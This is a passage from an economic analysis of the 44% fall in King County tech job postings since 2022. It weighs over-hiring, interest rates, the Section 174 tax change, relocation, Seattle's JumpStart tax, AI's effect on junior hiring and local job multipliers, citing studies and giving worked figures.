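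The comparison with other industries gives less support to the interest-rate explanation. Builders and home buyers borrow heavily, so construction should suffer when rates rise. According to Gergely, US construction postings in February 2025 were 25% above their level five years earlier, while software postings were about a third below theirs. Construction may have had other support, such as public spending, but high rates didn't cause a hiring slump in every rate-sensitive industry. In Seattle, the city's forecasters blame high rates for the slowdown in construction and list tech job cuts as a separate problem, according to Axios' *Seattle's economic engine is starting to sputter*.

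Gergely also concedes that interest rates don't explain why highly profitable companies such as Microsoft and Amazon slowed their hiring. This limitation matters more in King County than in a region of startups, because the county's two dominant employers can pay developers from current income.

Interest rates could still have affected tech companies through their shareholders. Halverson's *Why Seattle tech companies are still laying off workers* describes how investors soured on tech companies in 2022 and layoffs followed in 2023. When investors put less value on distant growth, executives have more reason to show profits now, and slowing hiring is a quick way to do that. This effect is plausible but hard to separate from over-hiring. Low rates had encouraged companies to expand, so the two explanations partly describe the same surplus staff.

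The Federal Reserve cut interest rates by 1.5 percentage points between September 2024 and November 2025. National software postings began to recover during that time, but Seattle's hardly changed. Rates were still far above zero, so a full recovery was unlikely, but Seattle's postings should have improved somewhat if borrowing costs had been the main thing keeping employers from hiring.

### The tax treatment of software development

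A company pays tax on its profit, so its tax bill depends on which costs it can deduct and when. Before 2022, US companies could deduct a developer's pay in the year they paid it. A 2017 law changed this for tax years beginning in 2022 or later. Under the revised Section 174 of the tax code, companies had to spread software development costs over five years if the work took place in the United States, and over 15 years if it took place abroad. They could deduct only a tenth of the domestic cost in the first year, because the law treated all the spending as if it began halfway through the year.

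Take a company with $10 million in revenue, $9 million in pay for US developers and no other costs. It earns $1 million a year, and the federal tax rate is 21%.

| Year under the new rule | Deduction for developers | Taxable profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the old rule, every year | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $210,000 |
| First | $0.9 million | $9.1 million | $1,911,000 |
| Second | $2.7 million | $7.3 million | $1,533,000 |
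| Third | $4.5 million | $5.5 million | $1,155,000 |
| Sixth and later | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $210,000 |

In the first year the company owes almost twice what it earned. Deductions from earlier years then build up, and by the sixth year its tax bill is back to normal. A small company without savings or a willing lender may have to cut jobs long before then.

The same rule costs a large company with plenty of cash much less. Employing a developer at $200,000 adds $37,800 to the first year's tax bill, but the company gets that money back through later deductions and loses only what it could have earned on it in the meantime. At 8% a year, that loss is about $7,100, or 3.6% of the developer's pay.

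This is too small to explain a 44% fall. Suppose employers responded by leaving jobs empty over two years until they had 3.6% fewer developers. In the earlier example of a workforce of 100,000 that advertises 18,000 jobs in a boom year, they would advertise 1,800 fewer jobs a year, or 10%. After that, postings would return almost to their old level.

Gergely reaches a similar conclusion, partly because he misdates the tax change. He places it in 2023 and argues that it couldn't have affected postings before 2024. It applied from the 2022 tax year, though some companies may have waited to see whether Congress would repeal it. His stronger argument is that postings fell similarly in Britain and France, where most employers had no reason to care about US tax law.

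Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in July 2025. Starting with the 2025 tax year, companies can again deduct US developers' pay immediately, but they must still spread the cost of foreign development over 15 years. Small businesses could also reclaim tax for years back to 2022, and larger ones could deduct their remaining costs over one or two years. If the old rule had been holding back many jobs, postings should have jumped after the change. But national software postings had begun to rise months before the law, and Seattle's were still close to their low in November 2025. Local postings probably rose modestly after that, and the law may have contributed, but its effect was far smaller than the original fall.

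### Work moved to other regions and countries

Companies learned to manage remote teams during the pandemic. Developers in Seattle cost more than those in most other places, so an employer could wait for someone there to leave and advertise the vacancy elsewhere. The company would be hiring as much as before, but the posting would no longer be counted in King County.

Microsoft's worldwide figures give little support to large-scale offshoring, the transfer of work to other countries.

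| Microsoft employees | United States | Other countries | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 122,000 | 99,000 | 55% |
| June 2023 | 120,000 | 101,000 | 54% |
| June 2025 | 125,000 | 103,000 | 55% |
| June 2026 | 121,000 | 102,000 | 54% |

Microsoft's US workforce shrank by 1,000 over four years while its foreign workforce grew by 3,000, according to the company and the earlier figures. But GeekWire's *Microsoft product R&D jobs decline for second straight year, new filing shows* reports that both shrank in the most recent year, by 4,000 jobs in the US and 1,000 elsewhere. These figures end just before July 2026, when thousands of US employees left under the company's first voluntary retirement programme.

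The count excludes contractors, and Microsoft doesn't publish the number of engineers in each country, so the company could have moved programming abroad while adding other staff in the United States. But steadily moving vacated jobs abroad on the scale of the fall in postings should have reduced the US share by more than a percentage point. Amazon gives no comparable split for its office staff, so Microsoft's figures aren't enough to determine whether moving jobs abroad explains the fall across the whole county.

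Some work may have moved to other US states. GeekWire's *Amazon’s total Washington state employment declines for the first time* reports that Amazon's Washington workforce fell by 3,000 between early 2023 and early 2024, to 87,000, while its workforce in Virginia, where it has a second headquarters, grew by 3,000. These figures could reflect a transfer but are not enough to establish one, because both include warehouse workers and neither tracks individual jobs. Amazon chose Virginia for that headquarters in 2018, well before postings began to fall.

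Amazon's growth in Virginia could explain only a small part of the fall. Even if the company had placed all 3,000 of those jobs in King County instead, with one advertisement each, the county would have had 250 more postings a month that year. The 44% fall represents an estimated loss of 1,700 to 3,300 new tech postings a month, so the Virginia jobs would account for 8% to 15% of it, and much less if many were in warehouses.

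Tech workers did not leave the Seattle area in large numbers, since CBRE's count of them grew between 2022 and 2025. Employers could have added some new jobs elsewhere instead, which would reduce local postings without shrinking the local workforce, but the available headcounts suggest that this was a minor cause.

### Seattle's JumpStart tax

Business groups in Seattle blame city taxes, particularly a payroll tax called JumpStart, for driving jobs away. The city council passed the tax in 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. Large employers pay it on the salaries of their highly paid workers. Fewer than 500 companies owe the tax, and the ten largest payers contribute 73% of the revenue, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Taxes in Seattle have grown 5 times faster than population*.

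Opponents of the tax argue that it makes a well-paid job more expensive in Seattle than in Bellevue, a 20-minute drive away, so employers put jobs in Bellevue. Downtown Seattle Association's *New report* (2026) puts the cost at $1,450 to $9,390 per job in 2026, calculated at the lowest salary in each tax band. Bellevue has no comparable tax. The association, which represents downtown businesses, also points to a loss of about 30,000 downtown jobs since 2020 and a 48% fall in the value of downtown offices between 2020 and 2025, while office values in downtown Bellevue rose 7%.

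The complaint has some support outside the business groups. An independent study commissioned by the city concluded that Seattle's tax structure is the only one among comparable cities that penalises hiring senior, highly paid workers, according to *Seattle economic study finds strong tech assets, a risky concentration* (Bishop, 2026).

Mayor Katie Wilson told GeekWire that the JumpStart tax had helped Seattle recover from the pandemic and avoid deep budget cuts that would have hurt the local economy. She blamed downtown's problems on causes including remote work, changes in the tech industry and national economic policy. In summer 2026 she was still considering expanding the tax, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle office vacancy crisis shifts tax burden onto renters*. Her September budget proposal instead left the rates unchanged and relied on spending cuts to close a $175 million deficit,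 as Schlosser (2026) reported in *Facing ‘seismic shifts’ in tech sector, Seattle mayor freezes JumpStart tax rates*.

Jon Scholes, who heads the association, called Bellevue "a pretty good control group" because it faced the same pandemic and the same changes in tech. But a control group should be unaffected by the treatment. If a company moves 1,000 jobs from Seattle to Bellevue, Seattle loses 1,000 and Bellevue gains 1,000, so the gap between them widens by 2,000 even though the region has lost no jobs.

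The move across Lake Washington also began before JumpStart. Amazon first signalled it in 2019, after political battles with the city council, according to KUOW's *As Seattle lost 10K Amazon employees, the company added corporate workers*. One battle was over an earlier tax on large employers, which the council passed and quickly repealed in 2018. So taxes may well have influenced Amazon's choice, but JumpStart can't have started the move. Total downtown employment peaked in 2019, according to GeekWire's *Seattle’s downtown paradox*.

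Amazon's office headcounts show how little a move to Bellevue changes the county total.

| Amazon office staff | Seattle | Bellevue | Both cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60,000 | 3,100 | 63,100 |
| About 2022 | 61,000 | 9,100 | 70,100 |
| 2023 | 55,000 | 10,000 | 65,000 |
| 2024 | 50,000 | 12,000 | 62,000 |
| Early 2025 | 50,000 | 14,300 | 64,300 |
| 2026 | 49,000 | 15,000 | 64,000 |

Between 2020 and 2026, Amazon's office jobs fell by 11,000 in Seattle and rose by 11,900 in Bellevue. Seattle alone had a severe decline, but the two cities together had slightly more Amazon staff at the end than at the beginning. The figures are rounded and come from various Amazon statements and news reports, including KUOW's *Amazon is now Bellevue's second largest employer* and *Amazon is no longer Seattle's top employer*, and KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off 84 employees in Seattle, Bellevue*. The 2023 figure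 for Bellevue includes neighbouring suburbs.

Seattle and Bellevue are both in King County, so the county's total doesn't change when Amazon advertises a developer job in Bellevue instead of Seattle. Such moves therefore can't explain any of the 44% fall. Seattle's JumpStart payroll tax could have contributed only if it led employers to put jobs outside the county or create fewer jobs overall.

Employment across all industries suggests that Seattle was not just losing jobs to Bellevue, across the lake. Seattle lost more than 18,000 jobs between 2024 and 2025, while Bellevue gained 5,375, according to KIRO 7's *Downtown Seattle accounts for roughly 70% of city's job losses* (2026). Even if every new job in Bellevue had come from Seattle, that would explain only 30% of Seattle's loss. Tacoma, which is outside the county, added just 662. The wider downturn also affected Bellevue, where employment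 was still 6% below its 2019 level.

The tax probably gave employers little reason to leave King County. At $9,390, it is about 2.5% of average pay in the county's information sector, though the tax is higher for the best-paid workers. A company that objected to it could avoid it by moving a few miles, without asking its staff to relocate to another region. Some employers may have put jobs in other states because they saw Seattle as hostile to business, but the local job counts don't show how many.

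JumpStart's timing also doesn't match the main fall in postings. The tax took effect in January 2021, and tech hiring boomed for more than a year afterwards. Companies can take years to change where they hire, so a delayed effect is possible, but it would have been gradual and could hardly have caused the sudden drop in late 2022.

### How much these causes explain together

The end of the pandemic boom and higher interest rates could together explain most of the 44% fall, and perhaps nearly all of the part before 2024. Their effects can't simply be added, because low interest rates helped fund the boom. The tax rule probably made the fall somewhat worse, especially at small companies. Relocation removed some postings, and JumpStart probably removed very few from the county as a whole.

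These causes don't explain why postings recovered so little after 2023. By late 2025 Amazon had worked through its pandemic surplus, interest rates had come down and Congress had restored the tax deduction, yet software postings in Seattle were still near their low. Slow hiring could have prolonged part of the weakness, since it discourages people from leaving their jobs, and employers then have fewer positions to refill. But turnover was low across the country, so this doesn't explain why Seattle did worse.

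Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, also separates the initial fall from the weak recovery. She told CIO Dive that overstaffing had partly caused the hiring slump and that AI had not, but that AI might be slowing the recovery in tech hiring.

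## Whether AI reduced tech hiring

If AI is slowing the recovery, as Ullrich suggested, it could be doing so in at least three ways. Companies may be using AI for work they would otherwise have hired people to do. They may be cutting staff to help pay for AI chips and data centres. They may also be holding back hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. News reports often describe all three as AI taking jobs, but each would produce a different pattern.

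| | Substitution | Funding | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When hiring falls | Once AI tools do useful work, and further as they improve | When spending on data centres surges, as in 2025 and 2026 | Once managers expect large gains, even if the tools are still weak |
| Which jobs | Work that is mostly writing code, especially junior work | Any well-paid job, including managers and recruiters | New positions more than existing ones, especially for juniors who need training |
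| Which employers | Any that use AI tools, including banks and hospitals | The few companies that build data centres | Any whose managers believe the forecasts |

All of these explanations can apply to one company, but they affect job seekers differently. A company that stopped hiring to pay for data centres may start again when construction slows, and one that expected too much of AI may find it still needs people. If AI is actually doing the work, the same jobs are less likely to return.

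### The first AI tools and the early fall

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months into the period over which Seattle-area tech postings fell 44%. By then, postings for computer jobs across Washington had dropped sharply, and Amazon had paused new corporate hiring.

One AI coding tool was available earlier. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, launched its assistant Copilot in June 2022. Early versions suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that such tools raised the number of software releases per developer by about 10%. That increase is too small to explain why Seattle's software postings on Indeed had fallen to about their 2025 level by late 2023. Employers' anticipation of AI could have started to reduce hiring in 2023, but it can't explain the decline in autumn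 2022.

Nationally, postings fell most between May 2022 and May 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but Indeed Hiring Lab notes that those declines also began before ChatGPT was released.

The recent recovery in job postings doesn't fit well with AI replacing workers on a large scale. US software postings began to recover around the launch of Claude Code, a coding agent that can write and change code across a whole project and is far more capable than autocomplete. By June 2026, those postings had risen almost 15%. In the year to May 2026, the occupations most exposed to AI generally had the largest rebounds.

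Lower interest rates and the restored tax deduction may have helped US developer postings rise. But developers' share of all postings also rose in most of the large economies that Indeed examined, where US tax law matters much less. The rise doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because postings started from a very low level and might have risen more without AI. Still, if AI had been rapidly replacing developers overall, their postings should have kept falling as the tools improved.

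### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI is replacing workers concerns age. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The three Stanford researchers first published their results in August 2025, and their latest revision extends the data to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much AI language models could do or speed up the tasks in each.

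Comparing people of the same age in more and less exposed occupations, they found a large gap among those aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at that age fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Employment of early-career developers fell 20%, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited in UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI*.

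Experienced workers had no comparable gap, though a slump in an occupation would normally affect 40-year-olds as well as 24-year-olds. The gap among young workers came from less hiring rather than more departures.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Each standard deviation increase in handing over tasks was associated with employment about 10 percentage points lower among young workers. There was no such decline with collaborative use.

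The decline has also steepened over time. Fortune (2026) reported that employment of young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI fell 2.8% in the period to April 2024 and by more than 4% a year after that. This could be because AI replaced more workers as the tools improved, or because employers hired less as they came to expect more of AI.

### Objections to the payroll study

In the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet call the AI explanation flawed. Interest rates began to rise months before ChatGPT's release and could have hurt the same occupations that were exposed to AI. Those occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so their decline might have been a return to normal.

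Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had already returned to their 2018–2019 position relative to the others. The gap has since grown by about 17 points. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates only changed the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 17.9% to 17.8%. But they concede that their measure of rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. It could easily miss the effect of high rates on a software startup.

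Education is a more serious problem for the study. College graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group, so the comparison is partly between graduate and non-graduate jobs. Adjusting for education cuts the gap from 18% to 9% in the main sample, and from 19% to 6% in another. The authors argue that this adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at reproducing the kind of knowledge that universities teach. That may be right, but graduates could also have done worse in the job market for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

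ADP's clients may not represent the whole economy either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13% in the payroll data but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The figures were much closer in professional, information and financial services, at 23% and 21%. Those industries employ most of Seattle's tech workers, so this objection matters less for them.

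SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.85 points in the least exposed. These figures mostly don't conflict with the payroll study, because they cover workers of all ages, and the study also found no widespread job losses in that group. The unemployment rate also excludes people who have stopped looking for work, as Ozimek and Goldschlag point out.

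The study's closest evidence on Seattle is a regional breakdown, in which employment of the young workers most exposed to AI fell about 21% in the West, compared with 7% in the South. It also fell more in the states where people use Claude most. This is consistent with AI as a cause, but the West also had the largest tech boom, and the end of that boom could also explain the larger fall there.

### Companies that bought Copilot

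Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't can be misleading, because growing companies buy more tools. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found that software engineering employment rose 1.8% at companies that adopted Copilot, relative to others. But employment had already been growing faster at those companies before they adopted Copilot.

The study used differences in when companies' contracts came up for review. Its 5,425 companies all paid for GitHub Enterprise, a service for managing software projects, and their review dates were set before Copilot's business version launched in January 2023. GitHub could sell Copilot at a review, so two similar companies could adopt it months apart just because their contracts came up at different times.

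A review raised the share of companies using Copilot by 19.3 percentage points within a year and lowered technical hiring by about 8%. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall belongs to the companies that adopted it because of a review. The researchers measured hiring in logarithms, so the calculation is:

effect of adoption = −0.087 ÷ 0.193 = −0.45, or a 36% fall in hiring

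Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45%. There was no detectable fall in hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers, who write less code, or of accountants and financial analysts. A general slump would probably have reduced hiring in those jobs too.

The estimates are very imprecise, as the 36% could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%, and the 45% anywhere from 1% to 85%. They apply to large companies, mostly during 2023 and 2024, and some of the people those companies didn't hire may have found jobs elsewhere. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, a journal article, reports the opposite result, that companies that adopted Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mostly at entry level. Unless that analysis fully accounts for growing companies being more interested in Copilot, the contract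 reviews are better evidence of AI's effect on hiring.

Hiring can fall sharply even if AI replaces few people. Companies in the sample hired about 2.5% of their workforce each month, or 30% a year. At that rate, an employer that needed 10% fewer people could get there without layoffs by cutting hiring by a third for a year. Raymond and Dillon found no rise in departures, and the drop in hiring had not detectably changed technical headcount after a year.

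### National employment of coders

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used a national household survey to count workers in occupations where programming is an important skill. These workers make up about 3.7% of US employment. Their number grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release, and growth slowed by 3.9 percentage points afterwards.

Some of that slowdown could reflect trouble in the industries that employ coders. Crane and Soto calculated how coder employment would have changed if coders had stayed the same share of each industry's workers. About 3 points of the slowdown remained after this adjustment, so employers seem to have shifted away from coders in particular. The slowdown also appears when they leave out the pandemic period or all of 2022 and 2023.

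AI is one possible reason for that shift. Companies that overhired developers during the pandemic would also have reduced coders' share of their staff, and companies that faced higher taxes on software development might have done the same. Coder employment was still growing, but much more slowly, and slower growth alone can sharply reduce postings.

### Senior jobs and AI skills

Senior roles accounted for 71% of the net increase in US software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%. The two groups overlap, since a posting for a senior AI engineer counts in both.

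This is consistent with AI replacing workers if companies now want experienced people to direct and check AI's work. But Indeed Hiring Lab doesn't give the senior share of existing postings, so the percentages don't show how much the mix of jobs changed. If that share was already close to 71%, employers were advertising more of the same mix.

Employers may also prefer senior candidates because so many are available. After several years of layoffs, a company can often hire someone with ten years' experience for a job that would once have gone to a graduate. In Raymond and Dillon's data, junior hiring rises and falls more with the economy than senior hiring, so a weak market would hurt junior workers more than senior workers even without AI.

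The divide between AI jobs and other tech jobs is clearer. Indeed Hiring Lab reported that at the end of 2025, US tech postings that mentioned AI were about 45% above their February 2020 level, while all tech postings were 34% below theirs. So postings that didn't mention AI must have fallen by more than 34%. It also reported that over 47% of software postings mentioned AI by April 2026.

Some of those postings are for people who build AI systems, but others may be for developers who would only use AI tools in their ordinary work. If employers add "AI" to ads for jobs they would have offered anyway, the number of AI jobs grows without any new demand. Pay suggests that some of the demand is real, since AI software developers earn a wage premium, according to Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell (Burleigh, 2026, *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing*).

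### How more output per developer changes hiring

AI tools now substantially raise developers' output of finished software, but they raise the amount of code much more. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. Using all the available kinds of AI tools raised developers' number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%.

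The gains shrink because people still have to decide what to build, check the code and release it, so speeding up one step helps little if the others take as long as before. More new apps appeared on most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of newly launched apps didn't rise on any of them. The marketplace data doesn't cover companies' internal software, which many developers work on.

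A study of a single software company shows the same bottleneck. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told several hundred engineers to double their completed code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there and found that output roughly doubled, but not until the tenth month. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with experience. The gains were similar for junior and senior engineers.

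The number of changes each reviewer handled also doubled. Automated tools did more of the checking, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the extra speed didn't produce an obvious rise in faulty code. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues consider its gains closer to an upper bound than to an average.

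Whether higher output leads to fewer developers depends on how much more software people want:

developers needed = software wanted ÷ software per developer

Suppose each developer produces 30% more, in line with the estimate for releases.

| Growth in the amount of software wanted | Change in developers needed |
|---|---|
| None | −23% |
| 15% | −12% |
| 30% | No change |
| 60% | +23% |

Software becomes cheaper to produce when developers get more done. Customers may then order projects that used to cost too much, and if orders grow faster than output per developer, companies need more developers. Economists call this elastic demand. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that past improvements in software productivity increased the number of developers in this way.

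Customers and companies need time to think of new uses for cheap software, so the extra demand may arrive years after the productivity gain. Crane and Soto also consider this extra demand more likely in the long run. In the meantime, companies that need fewer developers can leave vacancies unfilled.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developer jobs to grow despite AI, but slowly. It projects 10% more of these jobs nationally in 2035 than in 2025, according to UA.News. That is about 1% a year, far below the growth in coding jobs before ChatGPT.

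### Cutting jobs to pay for data centres

Caroline Walsh, of the research firm Gartner's human resources practice, told Halverson that layoffs at large tech companies may have more to do with AI's cost than with what it can do. "We're not seeing large companies lay off people just because of productivity gains," she said. In her view, companies that bet on AI need cash and can get it quickly by cutting staff.

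Most of the recent investment by large tech companies went into data centres and computer chips. Meta expected to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion on capital investment in 2026. Microsoft spent more than $88 billion in its financial year to June 2025, then $72.4 billion in the next six months, a pace about 65% higher.

Layoffs can pay for only a small part of this investment. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in the spring of 2026. If each job had cost it $400,000 a year, an assumed figure, the cuts would save $3.2 billion a year, less than 3% of what it planned to invest.

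But the saving from layoffs is more useful for protecting profits. Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it, while most wages reduce profit immediately. If $125 billion of equipment lasted five years, it would reduce yearly profit by $25 billion, and the layoffs would offset about an eighth of that. Falling share prices gave executives a reason to protect profits. By April 2026 Oracle's shares had fallen 25% that year and Microsoft's 21%, and an S&P analyst told Halverson that investors were losing patience.

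This explanation fits Seattle better than most places because its two dominant tech employers are both making these investments. It could help explain why local software postings stayed near their low in 2025 while national postings recovered. It works less well for Zillow, Expedia and T-Mobile, which also cut local jobs but aren't building data centres on anything like this scale.

The recent surge in spending also doesn't explain the fall in 2022 and 2023, which came before it, or why young workers did worse than older ones across many industries. A company saves more by cutting senior staff, who cost more, but it might still stop hiring juniors first because turning away applicants is easier than dismissing colleagues.

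### Hiring less because of what AI might do

Executives have planned for fewer staff. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that AI would probably shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. Managers who believe that have little reason to hire graduates who need two years of training.

In June 2025, the technology chief of the company that He and colleagues studied announced the target of doubling output. Output hardly changed at first and approached the target only in April 2026. Another company that set its hiring budget by a similar target would have cut recruitment most of a year before the extra output existed.

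Companies that expected too much from AI should have to hire again later. Walsh has seen something like this, with employers cutting people who "then come back as contractors because the work still needs to be done." In Seattle, job seekers and a staffing firm also describe a shift towards contract work. But employers may prefer contractors for other reasons, such as uncertainty about the economy or the cost of benefits.

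Substitution and anticipation are hard to tell apart because both reduce junior hiring without many layoffs. Separating them would require data on hiring and output at the same companies, to see which changed first. Neither the payroll study nor the Copilot study measures output, so they can't show whether companies stopped hiring because AI was doing the work or because managers thought it soon would.

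### Why employers' explanations are weak evidence

According to Halverson, employers blamed AI for about a quarter of the US job cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracked in a spring 2026 report, more than any other reason. The payments company Block and the network equipment maker Cisco have cited AI as a reason for job cuts. The information sector's layoff rate doubled to 2.4%, and Indeed Hiring Lab attributes part of that increase to AI.

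Seattle's large employers have given mixed explanations for job cuts. After Amazon announced its October 2025 cuts, Jassy told investors that they weren't really about money or AI, at least for the time being, and pointed to the company's culture. Four months earlier, he had told staff to expect AI to shrink the workforce. When Meta and Oracle made cuts in the spring of 2026, Halverson reported that some tech companies were telling employees they were removing layers of management and trimming teams that had over-hired.

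Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. "We need fewer people because of AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak". Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also sell AI services, so saying that AI has made their own staff more productive helps advertise those services. But a company may also understate AI's role to avoid angering its remaining employees or attracting attention from politicians.

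An executive who honestly attributes a layoff to AI may mean that AI already does the work, that AI costs too much, or that AI will do the work next year. The same round of layoffs can also include recruiters with no openings to fill, managers whose layer was removed, and engineers whose product was cancelled.

Most importantly, employers explain layoffs but rarely explain why they didn't advertise a job, for example after someone quit. Because the best evidence of AI's effect is in hiring, counts of the reasons for layoffs could miss most of its effect on postings, even if they overstate its role in job cuts.

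Local accounts have similar limits. In FOX 13 Seattle's *How AI is reshaping Seattle jobs, future workforce*, Ravish Gupta, a former Amazon engineer, said that his work had shifted from writing code to reviewing code written by AI agents, and that he gets much more done. He also said engineers with AI experience had found new jobs more easily. His research projects that job displacement in Seattle could reach San Francisco's current level by 2030, but this doesn't explain the fall in postings since 2022.

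### How much of the fall AI could explain

The studies allow a rough calculation, which assumes that AI caused all of each measured effect and that a tenth of workers are aged 22 to 25. It uses the earlier example of a workforce of 100,000 where employers advertise 18,000 jobs a year.

| Evidence | What it would mean | Fall in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer young developers | 2,000 fewer workers over about three and a half years | 3% |
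| Crane and Soto: growth 3 points slower | 3,000 fewer new positions a year | 17% |
| Raymond and Dillon: 36% less hiring at companies that adopt Copilot | 62% of companies adopt it, as in their sample by June 2025 | 22% |

The first estimate is low because it counts only missing young workers. The last could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, and it assumes that every company that adopted Copilot reacted like those that adopted it because of a contract review. Even so, the larger estimates would account for between two fifths and half of the 44% fall.

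The Copilot study is the strongest evidence that AI was a major cause. It compares similar companies and finds the fall where people write the most code, but none among accountants. Seattle-area companies employ many people to write code, and some of these companies build the AI tools. According to FOX 13 Seattle, Microsoft's own Future of Work report found that people early in their careers are struggling to find jobs as AI takes over entry-level tasks.

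The best argument that AI did not reduce tech hiring is that postings fell fastest when AI tools were weakest, then rose nationally as the tools became far more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that AI won't replace software engineers in the future either.

For the period up to the end of 2023, the order of events is the stronger argument, and it suggests that AI probably caused only a small part of the fall. The end of the hiring boom and higher interest rates explain it better. AI much more plausibly explains the weak recovery since then, especially for junior developers, though no study has measured its effect in King County. Spending on data centres may have reduced hiring there as much as any increase in developers' output from AI, because Amazon and Microsoft could cut local hiring to protect their profits whether or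 not the tools saved work.

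## What the fall means for the wider Seattle economy

Tech hiring affects people outside tech because tech workers' pay and tech companies' purchases support other jobs nearby. Economists call the number of additional jobs supported by each tech job the local job multiplier. It applies to jobs rather than postings, because if postings fall when fewer developers change employers, the same people are still earning salaries and spending them locally. An estimate of the effect on other jobs can therefore use the 14,500 information jobs that Washington lost between December 2022 and September 2026, but not the 44% fall in postings.

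### Estimates of the multiplier

Each tech job in Washington supports about three more across the state, according to a 2026 study cited by Clarridge and commissioned by the Washington Technology Industry Association, a trade group. Much of the effect comes from workers' spending at restaurants, shops and other businesses, and some from what tech companies buy. Studies of this kind usually start from an input-output model, a table of what each industry buys from the others. Community Attributes, a consultancy, built its multiplier in two stages for the *Information & Communication Technology Economic and Fiscal Impact Study* (2015), an earlier report in the association's series.

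The Washington Technology Industry Association's estimate of jobs per tech job has hardly changed in recent years, though it can appear to have. According to its *Washington tech sector accounts for 1.5 million jobs, report finds*, the sector had 360,900 jobs in 2022 and accounted for nearly 1.5 million "direct and indirect" jobs. The association described this as four jobs for each tech job, but the four must include the tech job itself.

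Three other jobs is a lot for one tech salary to support. Average pay in the state's information sector was $290,455 in 2025, against $96,434 for all workers, so three jobs at average pay would use up nearly all of it before any tax or saving. The estimate could still be right, because restaurant and shop jobs pay less than the average and tech companies' own purchases also support jobs, but it assumes that a large part of the money stays in Washington.

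Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a higher figure of five further jobs. He analysed 11 million workers in 320 metropolitan areas, according to Brookings' *Multiplier effects connecting the innovation and opportunity agendas*, which quotes his book. Instead of tracing purchases, his method compares places to measure how much more local service employment grew where high-tech employment grew more. A pleasant city might attract both engineers and restaurants, so in a 2010 paper Moretti used only the part of local growth that national trends in the city's industries would predict. He estimated 4.9 further jobs for each one in high-tech manufacturing. The Bay Area Council Economic Institute (2022), a business-backed research group, used the same framework and got 4.4. It attributes the large effect to tech workers' disposable income and to the clustering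 of tech companies, which attracts more companies and the firms that serve them.

### The prediction and the result

With the association's multiplier, the calculation for Washington is:

jobs lost in total = 14,500 × (1 + 3) = 58,000

Of these, 43,500 would be outside the information sector. The total is about 1.6% of all jobs in the state. With Moretti's multiplier of five, the number outside the sector would be 87,000.

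Employment in the region has not fallen on that scale. The Puget Sound Regional Council describes job growth in its four counties, which have most of the state's tech jobs, as stagnant since 2023. There was a loss in 2025, which Bishop (2026), in *‘The warning signs are flashing’*, puts at nearly 7,000 jobs, though Lichtenberg's figure was 13,000. Either is small beside 58,000. The most recent year allows a closer comparison, with a multiplier of three throughout:

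| Area and period | Information jobs | Predicted change in all jobs | Actual change in all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, year to June 2026 | −3,200 | −12,800 | −1,200 |
| King County, year to July 2026 | −800 | −3,200 | +6,700 |
| King County, year to September 2026 | −1,600 | −6,400 | +1,800 |

The state's total comes from the Washington Office of Financial Management's *July 2026 economic report* (2026). The office's *June 2026 economic report* (2026) showed a loss of 7,700 jobs in the year to May. The yearly change can evidently swing by several thousand from one month to the next, so a single row of the table is weak evidence.

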